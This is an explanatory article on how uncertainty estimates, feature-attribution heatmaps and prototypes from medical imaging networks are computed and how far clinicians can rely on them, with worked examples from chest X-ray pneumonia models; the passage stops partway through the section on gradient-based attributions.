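# Uncertainty estimates, feature attributions and prototypes from deep networks, and how far clinicians can rely on them

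## The three outputs and what it would mean to trust them

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, using weights that its developers fit to labelled examples. In medicine the input is usually an image or a patient's record, and the output is a probability of disease. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for clinicians by Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026), describes how radiologists already use such software when they read mammograms, look for lung nodules or check a scan for bleeding in the brain. A network has millions of weights, and nobody can tell by reading them why one patient scored high and another low. Researchers have therefore devised three outputs to accompany the probability: an estimate of how likely the prediction is to be wrong, a map of the parts of the input that drove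 it, and past cases that resemble the new one by the network's own measure. They disagree about how far a clinician should rely on any of these, partly because they have different ideas of what relying on them would mean.

### From a chest film to a probability

Suppose a patient with a cough and a fever has a chest X-ray. A network processes the image and outputs a 0.82 probability of pneumonia.

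Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues built a well-known network of this kind in *CheXNet* (2017). They trained the 121-layer network on more than 100,000 frontal chest films labelled for 14 diseases, and reported that it beat the average of four radiologists on a summary score for pneumonia. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues rebuilt the model and tested it on films from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a patient-care network in Indiana.

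In their version, software first shrinks the film to 224 by 224 pixels. Each layer then passes small filters over the output of the layer before it and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. Early filters respond to edges and textures, later ones to larger patterns. The last of these layers leaves a coarse grid of 7 by 7 positions with many numbers at each, which the network condenses into a list of 15 numbers. These are the film's internal features, written *h* below. They have no names, and no one of them need correspond to anything a radiologist would recognise. For pneumonia the network multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant *b*, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

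$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

A sum of 1.5 gives 0.82 and a sum of −1.5 gives 0.18. During training, an algorithm adjusts all the weights in small steps to reduce a penalty of −log *p* for a film with a pneumonia label and −log(1 − *p*) for a film without one.

This procedure does not make 0.82 a measure of how far to believe the answer. The formula yields a number between 0 and 1 for any input, including a photograph of a dog. The penalty falls whenever the output moves towards the label, however the network achieves this. The labels for the NIH and Mount Sinai films came from software that searched radiologists' written reports, so the network learned to predict what radiologists would write, not what a laboratory later confirmed. Only testing at each hospital can establish whether the score is calibrated, meaning that 82 of every 100 films with this score show pneumonia.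 Durak and colleagues compare the bare number to a pathology report that reads only "Malignant, confidence: 94%".

### What the usual performance figures leave open

Developers normally answer doubts about a model with test-set figures such as sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag. The model flags a patient when the predicted probability exceeds a threshold, and reducing that threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity.

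The chance that a flagged patient is ill depends on how common the disease is, as well as on the model's sensitivity and specificity. A 2020 study, *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, reports a sensitivity of 87.17% and a specificity of 89.69% for telling abnormal films from normal ones. About 66% of the test films were abnormal, and 94.3% of the films the model flagged were in fact abnormal. If the same sensitivity and specificity held for pneumonia at the hospitals in Zech's study, about 81% of flags would be correct at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of films carried a pneumonia label, and about 8% in Indiana, where 1.0% did.

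The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen diseased patient than to a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A high AUROC can still mislead. Zech and colleagues trained a network on films from Mount Sinai and the NIH together, and it scored 0.931 on new films from the same two places and 0.815 on films from Indiana. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. The jointly trained network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on NIH films alone, so a good part of the 0.931 probably came from telling the hospitals apart.

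The films make this possible, since a separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of those from NIH and Mount Sinai. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. A hospital's marker on the film is a typical example. Moving the model to Indiana is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Shift can harm even a model that uses no shortcuts, because new equipment changes how every film looks. A shortcut makes the harm worse, because the feature may disappear or predict something different even though the disease looks the same.

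Even an accurate figure measured at the clinician's own hospital is an average over patients, so the clinician can't tell from it whether a particular prediction with a confidence of 0.82 is wrong.

### What the clinician sees

An uncertainty estimate is a number or set that indicates how likely the prediction is to be wrong. On the screen it might be a range around the 0.82, a "low confidence" flag, or a short list of diagnoses the model cannot rule out, such as pneumonia and fluid around the lung. Some systems send the film to a human reader when the uncertainty is too high, which is called deferral. The estimate does not show why the prediction is uncertain, so a poor image and a patient unlike those in the training data may produce the same flag.

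A feature attribution gives each pixel or other input a score for its contribution to a single prediction. For an X-ray, the clinician sees the scores as a heatmap laid over the image, perhaps with a red patch over the lower right lung that fades to blue elsewhere. For a patient's record, the scores usually appear as a bar chart, with a long bar for a raised temperature, for example, and a short one for age.

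The third output is a prototype, a training image or part of one that the model compares with the new case to classify it. The screen might show a box around part of today's film beside a patch from another patient's old film and a similarity score. Similar-case retrieval looks much the same on the screen, but the software searches for old films with similar features inside the network only after the model has made its prediction, so the retrieved cases don't contribute to it.

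### Three tests of trust

Suppose a heatmap is red over the lower right lung. A clinician might want to know whether those pixels raised the model's predicted probability of pneumonia, whether there is pneumonia there, or whether looking at the map leads to better treatment. Each question needs its own evidence, and all three apply to uncertainty estimates and prototypes as well.

| | True to the model | Right about the patient | Useful to the decision |
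|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimate | It reflects how much the prediction would change under other weights that fit the training data as well | High values fall on the films that the model gets wrong | Clinicians catch more of the model's errors with it than without it |
| Heatmap | Changing the red pixels changes the probability | The red area covers what an expert would mark as diseased | Clinicians accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones more often |
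| Prototype or similar case | The match reflects the features the model uses | The earlier patient had the same disease, and the matched area shows it | The comparison improves the diagnosis or the treatment |

An output can pass one test and fail another. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) notes that the network in Zech's study picked up the word "portable", which technicians print on films from mobile machines. A heatmap with its brightest spot on that word would accurately show what the model relied on, but it would not mark a sign of disease in the patient. It could still be useful if the clinician understood it and discounted the 0.82.

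The reverse case is harder to catch. A method that coloured dense areas of any chest film, whatever the network had learned, would often colour the pneumonia in a patient who had it. Durak and colleagues call such a map plausible but unfaithful, where faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed. They consider this failure more worrying because nobody can tell the map from a faithful one by looking.

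Uncertainty estimates can also describe the networks accurately when the prediction is wrong. Five networks that all learned to rely on the hospital marker may agree closely that a film shows pneumonia. The small spread between them accurately measures their agreement, but the patient may still have clear lungs. An accurate output may also add little to what the clinician knows. For example, a retrieval system might find five true neighbours, all with confirmed pneumonia, after the radiologist has already made the diagnosis.

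Success on a technical measure is thus weak evidence of benefit. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* states that faithfulness scores, one such measure, do not correlate directly with clinical utility.

A clinician's confidence should not be one of the tests, because people can distrust advice and still follow it. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, distinguish trust, a psychological state, from reliance, which is practical dependence on a system. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report of a 2020 talk by the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, describes experts who rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from a machine, but followed it as often as less suspicious novices did. What matters for the patient is whether clinicians follow the model when it is wrong (overreliance) or ignore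 it when it is right (underreliance).

### Validate, simplify or explain

In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued against relying on explanations of single predictions. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument. They accept that explanation methods can be useful for understanding a model's general behaviour, but argue that the methods fail for a single patient because the user often cannot judge whether the explanation is sensible and falls back on intuition. In the running case, the radiologist sees red over the lower right lung and an opacity there, and concludes that the network detected the opacity, when it may have responded to the edge of a tube that crosses the same spot.

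On this view, confidence should come from rigorous testing. According to Cinà and colleagues, McCoy and co-authors make a stronger form of this argument, noting that doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, so long as trials show that they work. Afroogh and colleagues, including Ghassemi, want qualified experts to verify and certify the performance of AI systems instead of relying on after-the-fact explanations. But in her 2020 talk, Ghassemi also wanted explanations for auditing models, and said that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, which is close to what an uncertainty estimate is meant to provide.

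Validation also has limits. The Indiana test set contained only 39 films with pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval around the AUROC of 0.815 ran from 0.745 to 0.885. A larger study would narrow the interval but would not identify the patients on whom the model fails. Cinà and colleagues add that trials are slow and expensive, and that explanations can expose an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. They also think the objection about single patients depends on the data. If an attribution picks out glucose and body mass index, a clinician understands those quantities and can ask whether they make sense, whereas a pixel has no such meaning. They concede that when a patch of an image is highlighted, we do not know whether the model is detecting the same feature we see. This is a large concession for chest films.

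Rudin rejects the choice between an opaque model with an explanation and one without. Her central argument is that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would itself be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases. This argument applies most directly to methods that build a second, simpler model to imitate the first. Heatmaps don't imitate the model, and she objects to them because they don't show what the network does with the area they highlight. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on one photograph of a dog look essentially the same.

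She recommends models whose own computation people can follow, and argues that they need not be less accurate. Many models usually achieve nearly the same accuracy on a finite dataset, she reasons, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably interpretable. She also proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box when an interpretable model performs as well.

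The argument is strongest for tables of meaningful measurements, where she reports that simple and complex methods often perform similarly. For images she relies on prototype networks, which were about as accurate as the networks they were derived from, but her worked example is identifying a sparrow. She also admits that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build. A visible computation doesn't guarantee a better decision, either. In a talk reported by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Ghassemi cited an experiment in which people caught fewer of a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula than when it was hidden.

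Fan (2025), in *Integrating Explainability and Uncertainty Estimation in Medical AI*, starts from the problem that a heatmap shows what influenced a prediction but not how reliable it is, while an uncertainty score shows how uncertain the prediction is but not why. Fan wants systems that trace the uncertainty to a cause, such as an imaging artefact or too few training patients of a certain kind, because different causes call for different responses. A clinician can repeat a blurred film, but if the model has seen few patients like this one, a second film will not help and the case should go to a colleague.

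The proposal is a position paper without an experiment, and Fan acknowledges that there is no established framework for judging explanations and uncertainty estimates together. Combining them is also risky because both usually come from the same network and the same training data. A shortcut learned by the network could produce both low uncertainty and a persuasive heatmap on the same film, and a clinician might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

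## How a network's uncertainty is estimated

The simplest uncertainty estimate is the probability the network already outputs. If a network gives a chest film a 0.82 probability of pneumonia, it gives 0.18 to "no pneumonia", and a clinician could read 0.18 as the chance of a wrong answer. That reading is right only if the network is well calibrated, and developers can measure and partly correct its calibration. Most other methods compare several predictions for the same film, measure how far the film lies from the training films, or turn the probabilities into a list of possible diagnoses.

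### Measuring and repairing calibration

Researchers usually check the calibration of a network's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own predicted class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

where *ŷ* is the predicted class, *y* the true one and *p̂* the confidence. Nobody can check this for every value of *p* with a finite number of cases, so developers sort the test cases into bins by confidence, for example ten bins of equal width. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against the bin's confidence. For a calibrated network the bars end on the diagonal, and bars that fall short of it mean overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

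$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here *n_b* is the number of cases in bin *b*, *n* is the total, acc is the share of correct predictions in the bin and conf is the average confidence in the bin. Suppose a network classifies 100 films. On 60 of them, its average confidence is 95% and it gets 54 right (90%). On the other 40, its average confidence is 70% and it gets 24 right (60%). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

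A network can have a low ECE even if its probabilities are uninformative or wrong. A rule that gives every patient at Mount Sinai a 34.2% probability of pneumonia, the hospital's rate in Zech's study, has an ECE of zero there but cannot distinguish patients who have pneumonia from those who don't. Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose 72% of films with a score of 0.82 show pneumonia, and 8% of films with a score of 0.18 do. The network's confidence is 0.82 in both groups, and it is right about 72% of the high-scoring films and 92% of the low-scoring ones. If the groups are equally large, its average accuracy is 82% and the ECE is again zero, although a patient with a score of 0.82 has only a 72% chance of pneumonia. For clinical use, the diagram should therefore plot the predicted probability of disease rather than the confidence.

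Many studies also report the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted probability of disease and *y* is 1 for disease and 0 for none. The negative log-likelihood is the training penalty, −log of the probability given to the correct answer, computed on test cases. Both get worse when a model gives everybody the same probability. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) includes them to check that its findings do not depend on the choice of ECE.

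In theory, ordinary training should produce calibrated probabilities. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, point out that the usual training penalty is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. But that expectation is over all possible patients, whereas a network is fitted to a finite training set. Guo and colleagues describe how a network that already classifies almost every training case correctly can still reduce the penalty by raising its confidence. In one of their runs on photographs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% during part of training while the penalty on test cases got worse. They also found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks, though they did not claim to have established the cause.

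Their remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw score by a single number *T* before the conversion to a probability. For a two-class network with raw score *z*,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

Developers choose the *T* that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out cases. In the running example, the probability of 0.82 comes from a raw score of 1.5. With *T* = 2, the score becomes 0.75 and the probability drops to 0.68. For a 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 classes, Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% by fitting *T*, which took a fraction of a second.

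Dividing the scores by *T* keeps them in the same order. In a two-class problem, it therefore changes neither the predicted class nor the ranking of films from most to least certain, so a hospital that defers the least certain tenth of its films would defer the same ones either way. Dividing by *T* also can't correct for a change in how common the disease is. Suppose 0.82 is a calibrated probability for a film at Mount Sinai, and the network moves to the Indiana hospitals, where 1.0% of films carried a pneumonia label. If pneumonia and healthy lungs look the same in both places, the correct probability for the same film in Indiana is about 0.08. No value of *T* can produce this, because a positive score divided by *T* stays positive, which keeps the probability above 0.5. Platt scaling, an older method that replaces *z*/*T* with *az* + *c*, can produce it with a negative *c*, but someone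 has to fit *c* on labelled films from Indiana.

Deep networks are not always overconfident. *VOLTA* (2026) cites work from 2021 in which vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were both accurate and well calibrated. This result does not necessarily hold in medicine. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) report ECEs from 0.045 to 0.257 for the same vision transformer across three eye diseases. Part of the gap may arise because they gave the rarer class extra weight in training, which tends to inflate the predicted probability of a rare disease.

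### Several predictions for one film

Even a perfectly calibrated probability of 0.5 is ambiguous. The film may be so unclear that any good network would output 0.5, or the training data may contain too few similar films to settle the answer. The first kind of uncertainty, called aleatoric, remains however much training data there is. More data would remove the second kind, called epistemic.

Bayesian statistics offers a way to separate them. Many settings of the weights *w* fit the training data *D* about equally well. A Bayesian network does not commit to one of them. It averages the predictions of all settings, each in proportion to how plausible the data make it:

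$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

If the plausible settings give different predictions for film *x*, the data do not determine the answer. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so practical methods average a small number of predictions, which may not be representative.

Monte Carlo dropout gets these predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step, so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Developers normally stop doing this when training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, keep it on, pass the same input through the network *N* times with different units off each time, and compute the mean and the variance of the outputs:

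$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n, \qquad \text{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n^2 - \bar{p}^2$$

If five passes give 0.91, 0.74, 0.86, 0.69 and 0.90, the prediction is 0.82 with a standard deviation of about 0.09. A network that already used dropout needs no retraining, but each film takes *N* passes. Jebeli and colleagues used 50. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports that going beyond 20 to 30 passes adds little, and that the quality of the estimate depends on which layers contain dropout.

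Researchers disagree about how to interpret the 0.09. Gal and Ghahramani derived a mathematical link between dropout training and approximate Bayesian inference in a model called a deep Gaussian process. They also fitted networks to records of atmospheric carbon dioxide and tested them far beyond the dates in the training data. An ordinary network predicted an absurd value there with high confidence. With dropout left on, the prediction was still absurd, but the spread indicated that it was uncertain. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues question the Bayesian interpretation. They argue that any sensible approximation to the Bayesian answer has to depend on the training data, whereas developers often fix the dropout rate without consulting the data.

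Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested Monte Carlo dropout on points generated from a known curve, with a gap in the middle. They fitted small networks to 15, 50 or 150 of the points. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian network that sampled its weights properly both became less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the spread of the dropout predictions stayed nearly constant everywhere. It widened in the gap only when they pooled dropout networks trained from different random starts, a hybrid that *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) lists as ensemble Monte Carlo dropout. These were toy problems with 32 units per layer, and Djupskås and colleagues want more experiments before anyone rejects the method. Still, the gap resembles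 the case of a patient unlike those in the training data, when a clinician most needs to know that a prediction is uncertain.

Test-time augmentation alters the image while keeping the network fixed. The software makes randomly modified copies of each image, 20 in Jebeli's benchmark, and measures how much the network's predictions vary across them. The spread shows how sensitive the prediction is to changes that should not affect the diagnosis, such as a slight rotation. It does not directly measure gaps in the training data.

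A deep ensemble consists of several complete networks and averages their predicted probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks. Each trains on the whole dataset, but with different random starting weights and the cases in a different order. The networks end up different because training can settle on many sets of weights. The researchers got worse results when they gave each network its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct cases.

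An ensemble of five networks requires five training runs and five passes per film, whereas dropout needs one trained network and repeated passes, as *QUTCC* (2025) notes. Jebeli and colleagues avoided most of the ensemble's extra computation by training five final layers on top of one frozen network. These layers can weigh the image features differently, but they all use the same features, so the spread of their predictions probably leaves out much of the epistemic uncertainty.

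*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) says that dropout underestimates epistemic uncertainty and that ensembles are generally better calibrated. This judges ensembles only relative to dropout. Ordinary ensemble training does not reward the networks for disagreeing on unfamiliar films. They disagree because their random starting weights happened to lead them to different solutions, and on some films they may not disagree at all.

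### Splitting the total into noise and disagreement

The standard deviation of an ensemble measures disagreement and ignores how unsure each member is. Entropy puts both on one scale. For a probability *p* of disease,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when *p* is 0.5. At 0.82 it is 0.68 bits. For *N* ensemble members with average probability *p̄*, the total splits exactly into two parts:

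$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n H(p_n)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_n H(p_n)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

Researchers estimate aleatoric uncertainty with the expected entropy, which is the average of the members' individual entropies. They estimate epistemic uncertainty with the mutual information, which is the total entropy minus the expected entropy and is zero only if all members give the same probability.

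Suppose three ensemble members output probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The members' own entropies are 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.65. The remaining 0.35 bits are due to disagreement between members. Three members that all output 0.5 have the same average and total uncertainty but no disagreement.

| Outputs of the three members | Average | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
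|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

If a screen showed only the average, the top two films would look alike, and clinicians would miss the difference in cause that Fan wants them to see.

The parts sum exactly to the total, but their names are an interpretation. The expected entropy measures noise correctly only if the ensemble members are calibrated. The zero in the last row of the table means only that the three networks agree, perhaps because they rely on the same shortcut.

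### Evidence and distance in a single pass

Evidential networks try to provide the same information in one pass. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replace the network's last step, which normally turns scores into probabilities, with one that outputs a non-negative amount of evidence *e_k* for each of *K* classes. The probabilities and an uncertainty *u* follow from these amounts:

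$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k + 1), \qquad p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

With no evidence for any class, all classes are equally probable and *u* is 1. As the evidence grows, *u* shrinks towards 0. The numbers *e_k* + 1 define a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, and more evidence makes this distribution narrower.

Two films can therefore have the same probability but different uncertainty. If the network outputs 40 units of evidence for pneumonia and 8 against, *S* is 50, the probability is 0.82 and *u* is 0.04. With 7.2 units for and 0.8 against, *S* is 10 and the probability is still 0.82, but *u* is 0.2.

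The training penalty is the squared error of the probabilities plus the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, so evidence for the correct class reduces it. A further term pushes evidence for wrong classes towards zero, and its weight rises to full strength over the first ten rounds of training. To demonstrate the result, Sensoy and colleagues gradually rotated a handwritten 1. Between 60 and 100 degrees, an ordinary network classified the digit as a 2 with high probability, whereas the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply from about 50 degrees.

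"Evidence" here is an output that the network learns to produce, not a count of similar training cases, and the training data contain no correct value for it. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* cites a finding that networks with different epistemic estimates can reach the same training loss, so a good fit to the data does not show that *u* is the right size.

Another approach is to ask directly whether the film resembles the training films. Distance-based methods do this with the network's internal features, the list *h* from which it computes its answer. Developers run the training films through the finished network and record the average feature list *μ_c* for each class *c*, along with a covariance matrix Σ that describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new film the software computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

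$$d^2(h) = \min_c\, (h - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h - \mu_c)$$

The matrix accounts for how much each feature varies, because the same difference can be large for one feature and trivial for another. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 4, a film 3 units from the average on the first has a squared distance of 9, while a film 3 units from the average on the second has a squared distance of 0.56. A simpler variant stores the features of every training film and measures the distance to the nearest few. Both methods need one pass through the network per film and a little extra arithmetic.

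The distance has no natural scale, so developers set a threshold using familiar films held back from training. If they set it at the 95th percentile of those films' distances, 5% of familiar films will trigger a warning by design.

A film's distance from the training data does not give the probability that the network will misclassify it. A film with a rare implant may lie far from the training data and still be easy to classify, while an ambiguous film may lie well within it. The distance also depends on which details the network's features retain. A network trained only to detect pneumonia may discard the details that would reveal an unfamiliar disease, and a film showing that disease will then appear close to ordinary ones.

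### A list of diagnoses with a chosen error rate

Conformal prediction produces a list of possible diagnoses. Developers decide in advance how often the list should contain the true diagnosis, and the method makes the list as long as that requires. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, trace the idea to Gammerman, Vovk and their research group in the 1990s. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained network but needs a calibration set of labelled cases not used in training.

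1. Choose the target coverage 1 − *α*, for example 90%.
2. For each of the *n* calibration cases, compute a score *s* = 1 − (the probability that the network gave to the true diagnosis). A high score means that the network did badly on that case.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold *q* is the score at position *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up to a whole number.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

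With 19 calibration cases and a 90% target, *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. Say that score is 0.74. The list for a new film then includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.74 = 0.26. If the network outputs 0.55 for pneumonia, 0.30 for fluid around the lung, 0.10 for a collapsed lung and 0.05 for no disease, the list is pneumonia and fluid.

The number 18 comes from an argument about ranks. The new patient's score cannot be computed yet, because the true diagnosis is unknown, but it would bring the total to 20 scores. If the new patient is exchangeable with the 19 calibration patients, meaning that the order in which the 20 arrived carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. It is among the lowest 18 with probability 18/20, and in that case the list contains the true diagnosis. The same reasoning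 sets a minimum size for the calibration set. With eight cases, the formula requires the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist, so the list would have to include every diagnosis.

The method controls how often lists are right across all patients, so the 90% doesn't necessarily apply to an individual patient. The rate among patients who get a particular list may be higher or lower. Bellotti and Zhao therefore go too far when they say, in an example, that a patient whose 95% list contains diseases B and D has a 95% probability of having one of the two.

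Coverage also doesn't measure whether the list is useful. The rank argument holds for a poor network as well as a good one, but the poor network produces longer lists. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness*, Hu, Tripodi and colleagues (2026) set a 90% coverage target for a three-class genetic marker in breast cancer. Their models were right about 60% of the time, and the lists contained two of the three classes on average. For a yes-or-no question, a list with both answers amounts to "don't know". A list can also be empty if no diagnosis reaches the required probability.

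The extra computation is small, since each film needs one pass and a comparison with *q*. The main drawback is the need for labelled cases. Jebeli and colleagues set aside a fifth of their test pool for calibration and left it out of all their final measurements.

### Confidence from language models

The methods described so far assume a fixed list of classes. A language model instead generates free text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a vision-language model does this from an image and a written question. Such a model might answer "probable pneumonia in the right lower lobe". Multiplying the probabilities it computes for each token gives the probability of that exact wording. Other wordings with much the same meaning, such as "right basal pneumonia", have their own probabilities, so the probability of any one wording is a poor guide to whether the diagnosis is right.

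The easiest alternative is stated confidence, which means prompting the model to give a percentage along with the diagnosis. This adds only a few tokens and works with commercial models that return only text. However, the model generates "90%" the same way it generates the rest of the answer, and no step counts past errors. Developers have to test with a reliability diagram whether answers with "90%" are right nine times in ten.

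Uncertainty is simpler to estimate for multiple-choice questions because there are only a few possible answers. In *UQMIA*, Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues (2026) put 100 four-option questions about uncertainty methods to 20 language models and measured how well each model's confidence in its chosen option separated right answers from wrong ones. When the software added relevant passages from their tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging to the prompt, the average AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.788 and average accuracy rose from 68.0% to 74.2%. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the questions tested textbook knowledge rather than diagnosis.

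Uncertainty can also be estimated from how often a language model's answers agree, without having the model output a confidence score. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers. Software can submit the question ten times, for example, and count how often the most common diagnosis appears. This rate depends on a setting called temperature, which divides the token scores by *T*, as temperature scaling does. A higher *T* makes the answers more varied, so seven matching answers out of ten do not mean a 70% chance of being right.

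Semantic entropy refines this count. The software groups the sampled answers by meaning, often with another language model that checks whether each of two answers implies the other, and computes the entropy over the groups. Suppose six of ten answers mean pneumonia, three mean heart failure and one means a collapsed lung:

$$-(0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 1.30 \text{ bits}$$

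If all ten answers were worded differently and the software counted each as a separate answer, the entropy would be log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and most of it would reflect phrasing. The method requires generating ten answers per question and comparing them, and the result depends on how they are grouped, for example on whether "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" count as the same answer. Like an ensemble, the method measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake ten times has a semantic entropy of zero.

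A linear probe uses the model's internal computation instead of its text. At each token the model computes a hidden state, a list of often several thousand numbers from which it derives the next token. Developers run the model on questions with known answers, save the hidden state at a fixed point such as the last token of the answer, and mark each answer as right or wrong. They then fit a weight for every number in the list:

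$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v \cdot h + c)}}$$

Here *h* is the hidden state, *v* the list of fitted weights, *c* a constant and *q* the estimated probability that the answer is correct. The same formula turned the features of a chest film into a probability of pneumonia, with the disease in place of "the answer is correct". Fitting the probe does not change the language model. Once fitted, the probe needs no repeated sampling, but it does need access to the hidden states, which many commercial models do not provide.

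A probe that predicts whether answers are correct shows that the hidden state contains information correlated with correctness, but that information may be as simple as the topic. If a model does well on common fractures and badly on rare tumours, a probe can separate right answers from wrong ones by detecting the topic, without detecting anything about the particular answer. Developers can check for this shortcut by testing the probe within a single topic, where the topic no longer predicts correctness.

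## How feature attributions are computed

If a model's score is a weighted sum of features, it needs no separate attribution method, because each feature contributes its weight times its value and these contributions add up to the score. The last step of the pneumonia network has this form, but its features are the unnamed internal features *h*. Clinicians need contributions from pixels or laboratory values. In the layers between those inputs and *h*, the effect of one input depends on the others, so there is no single correct way to divide the score among the inputs. Researchers have defined "contribution" in several ways, and two maps of the same film can differ only because they use different definitions.

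### Gradients

The gradient of the output *F* with respect to a pixel *x_i* is the rate at which the output changes as that pixel gets brighter. A plain gradient map shows its size:

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

One backward pass through the network computes the gradient of the prediction with respect to every pixel. The map shows the absolute value of each gradient, so bright spots mark the pixels where a tiny change would move the prediction most. Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan (2020) point out in *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* that the absolute value hides the direction of the change, so the map cannot separate evidence for pneumonia from evidence against it.

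A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an input, so it can be 0 even for an input that contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, although *x* is the only reason the output isn't 0. Something similar can happen on an X-ray when a finding is so obvious that making it slightly fainter wouldn't change the network's output.

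Plain gradient maps also look speckled. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over *N* copies of the image with random noise *ε* added:

$$M_i^{\text{SG}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial F(x+\varepsilon_n)}{\partial x_i}$$

The usual noise level is 10–20% of the range of pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). The original paper, *SmoothGrad* (2017), reports that the averaging also makes other gradient-based maps more visually coherent. A more coherent map is easier to read, but it shows the network's average sensitivity over noisy copies of the patient's film, and it isn't necessarily more accurate.

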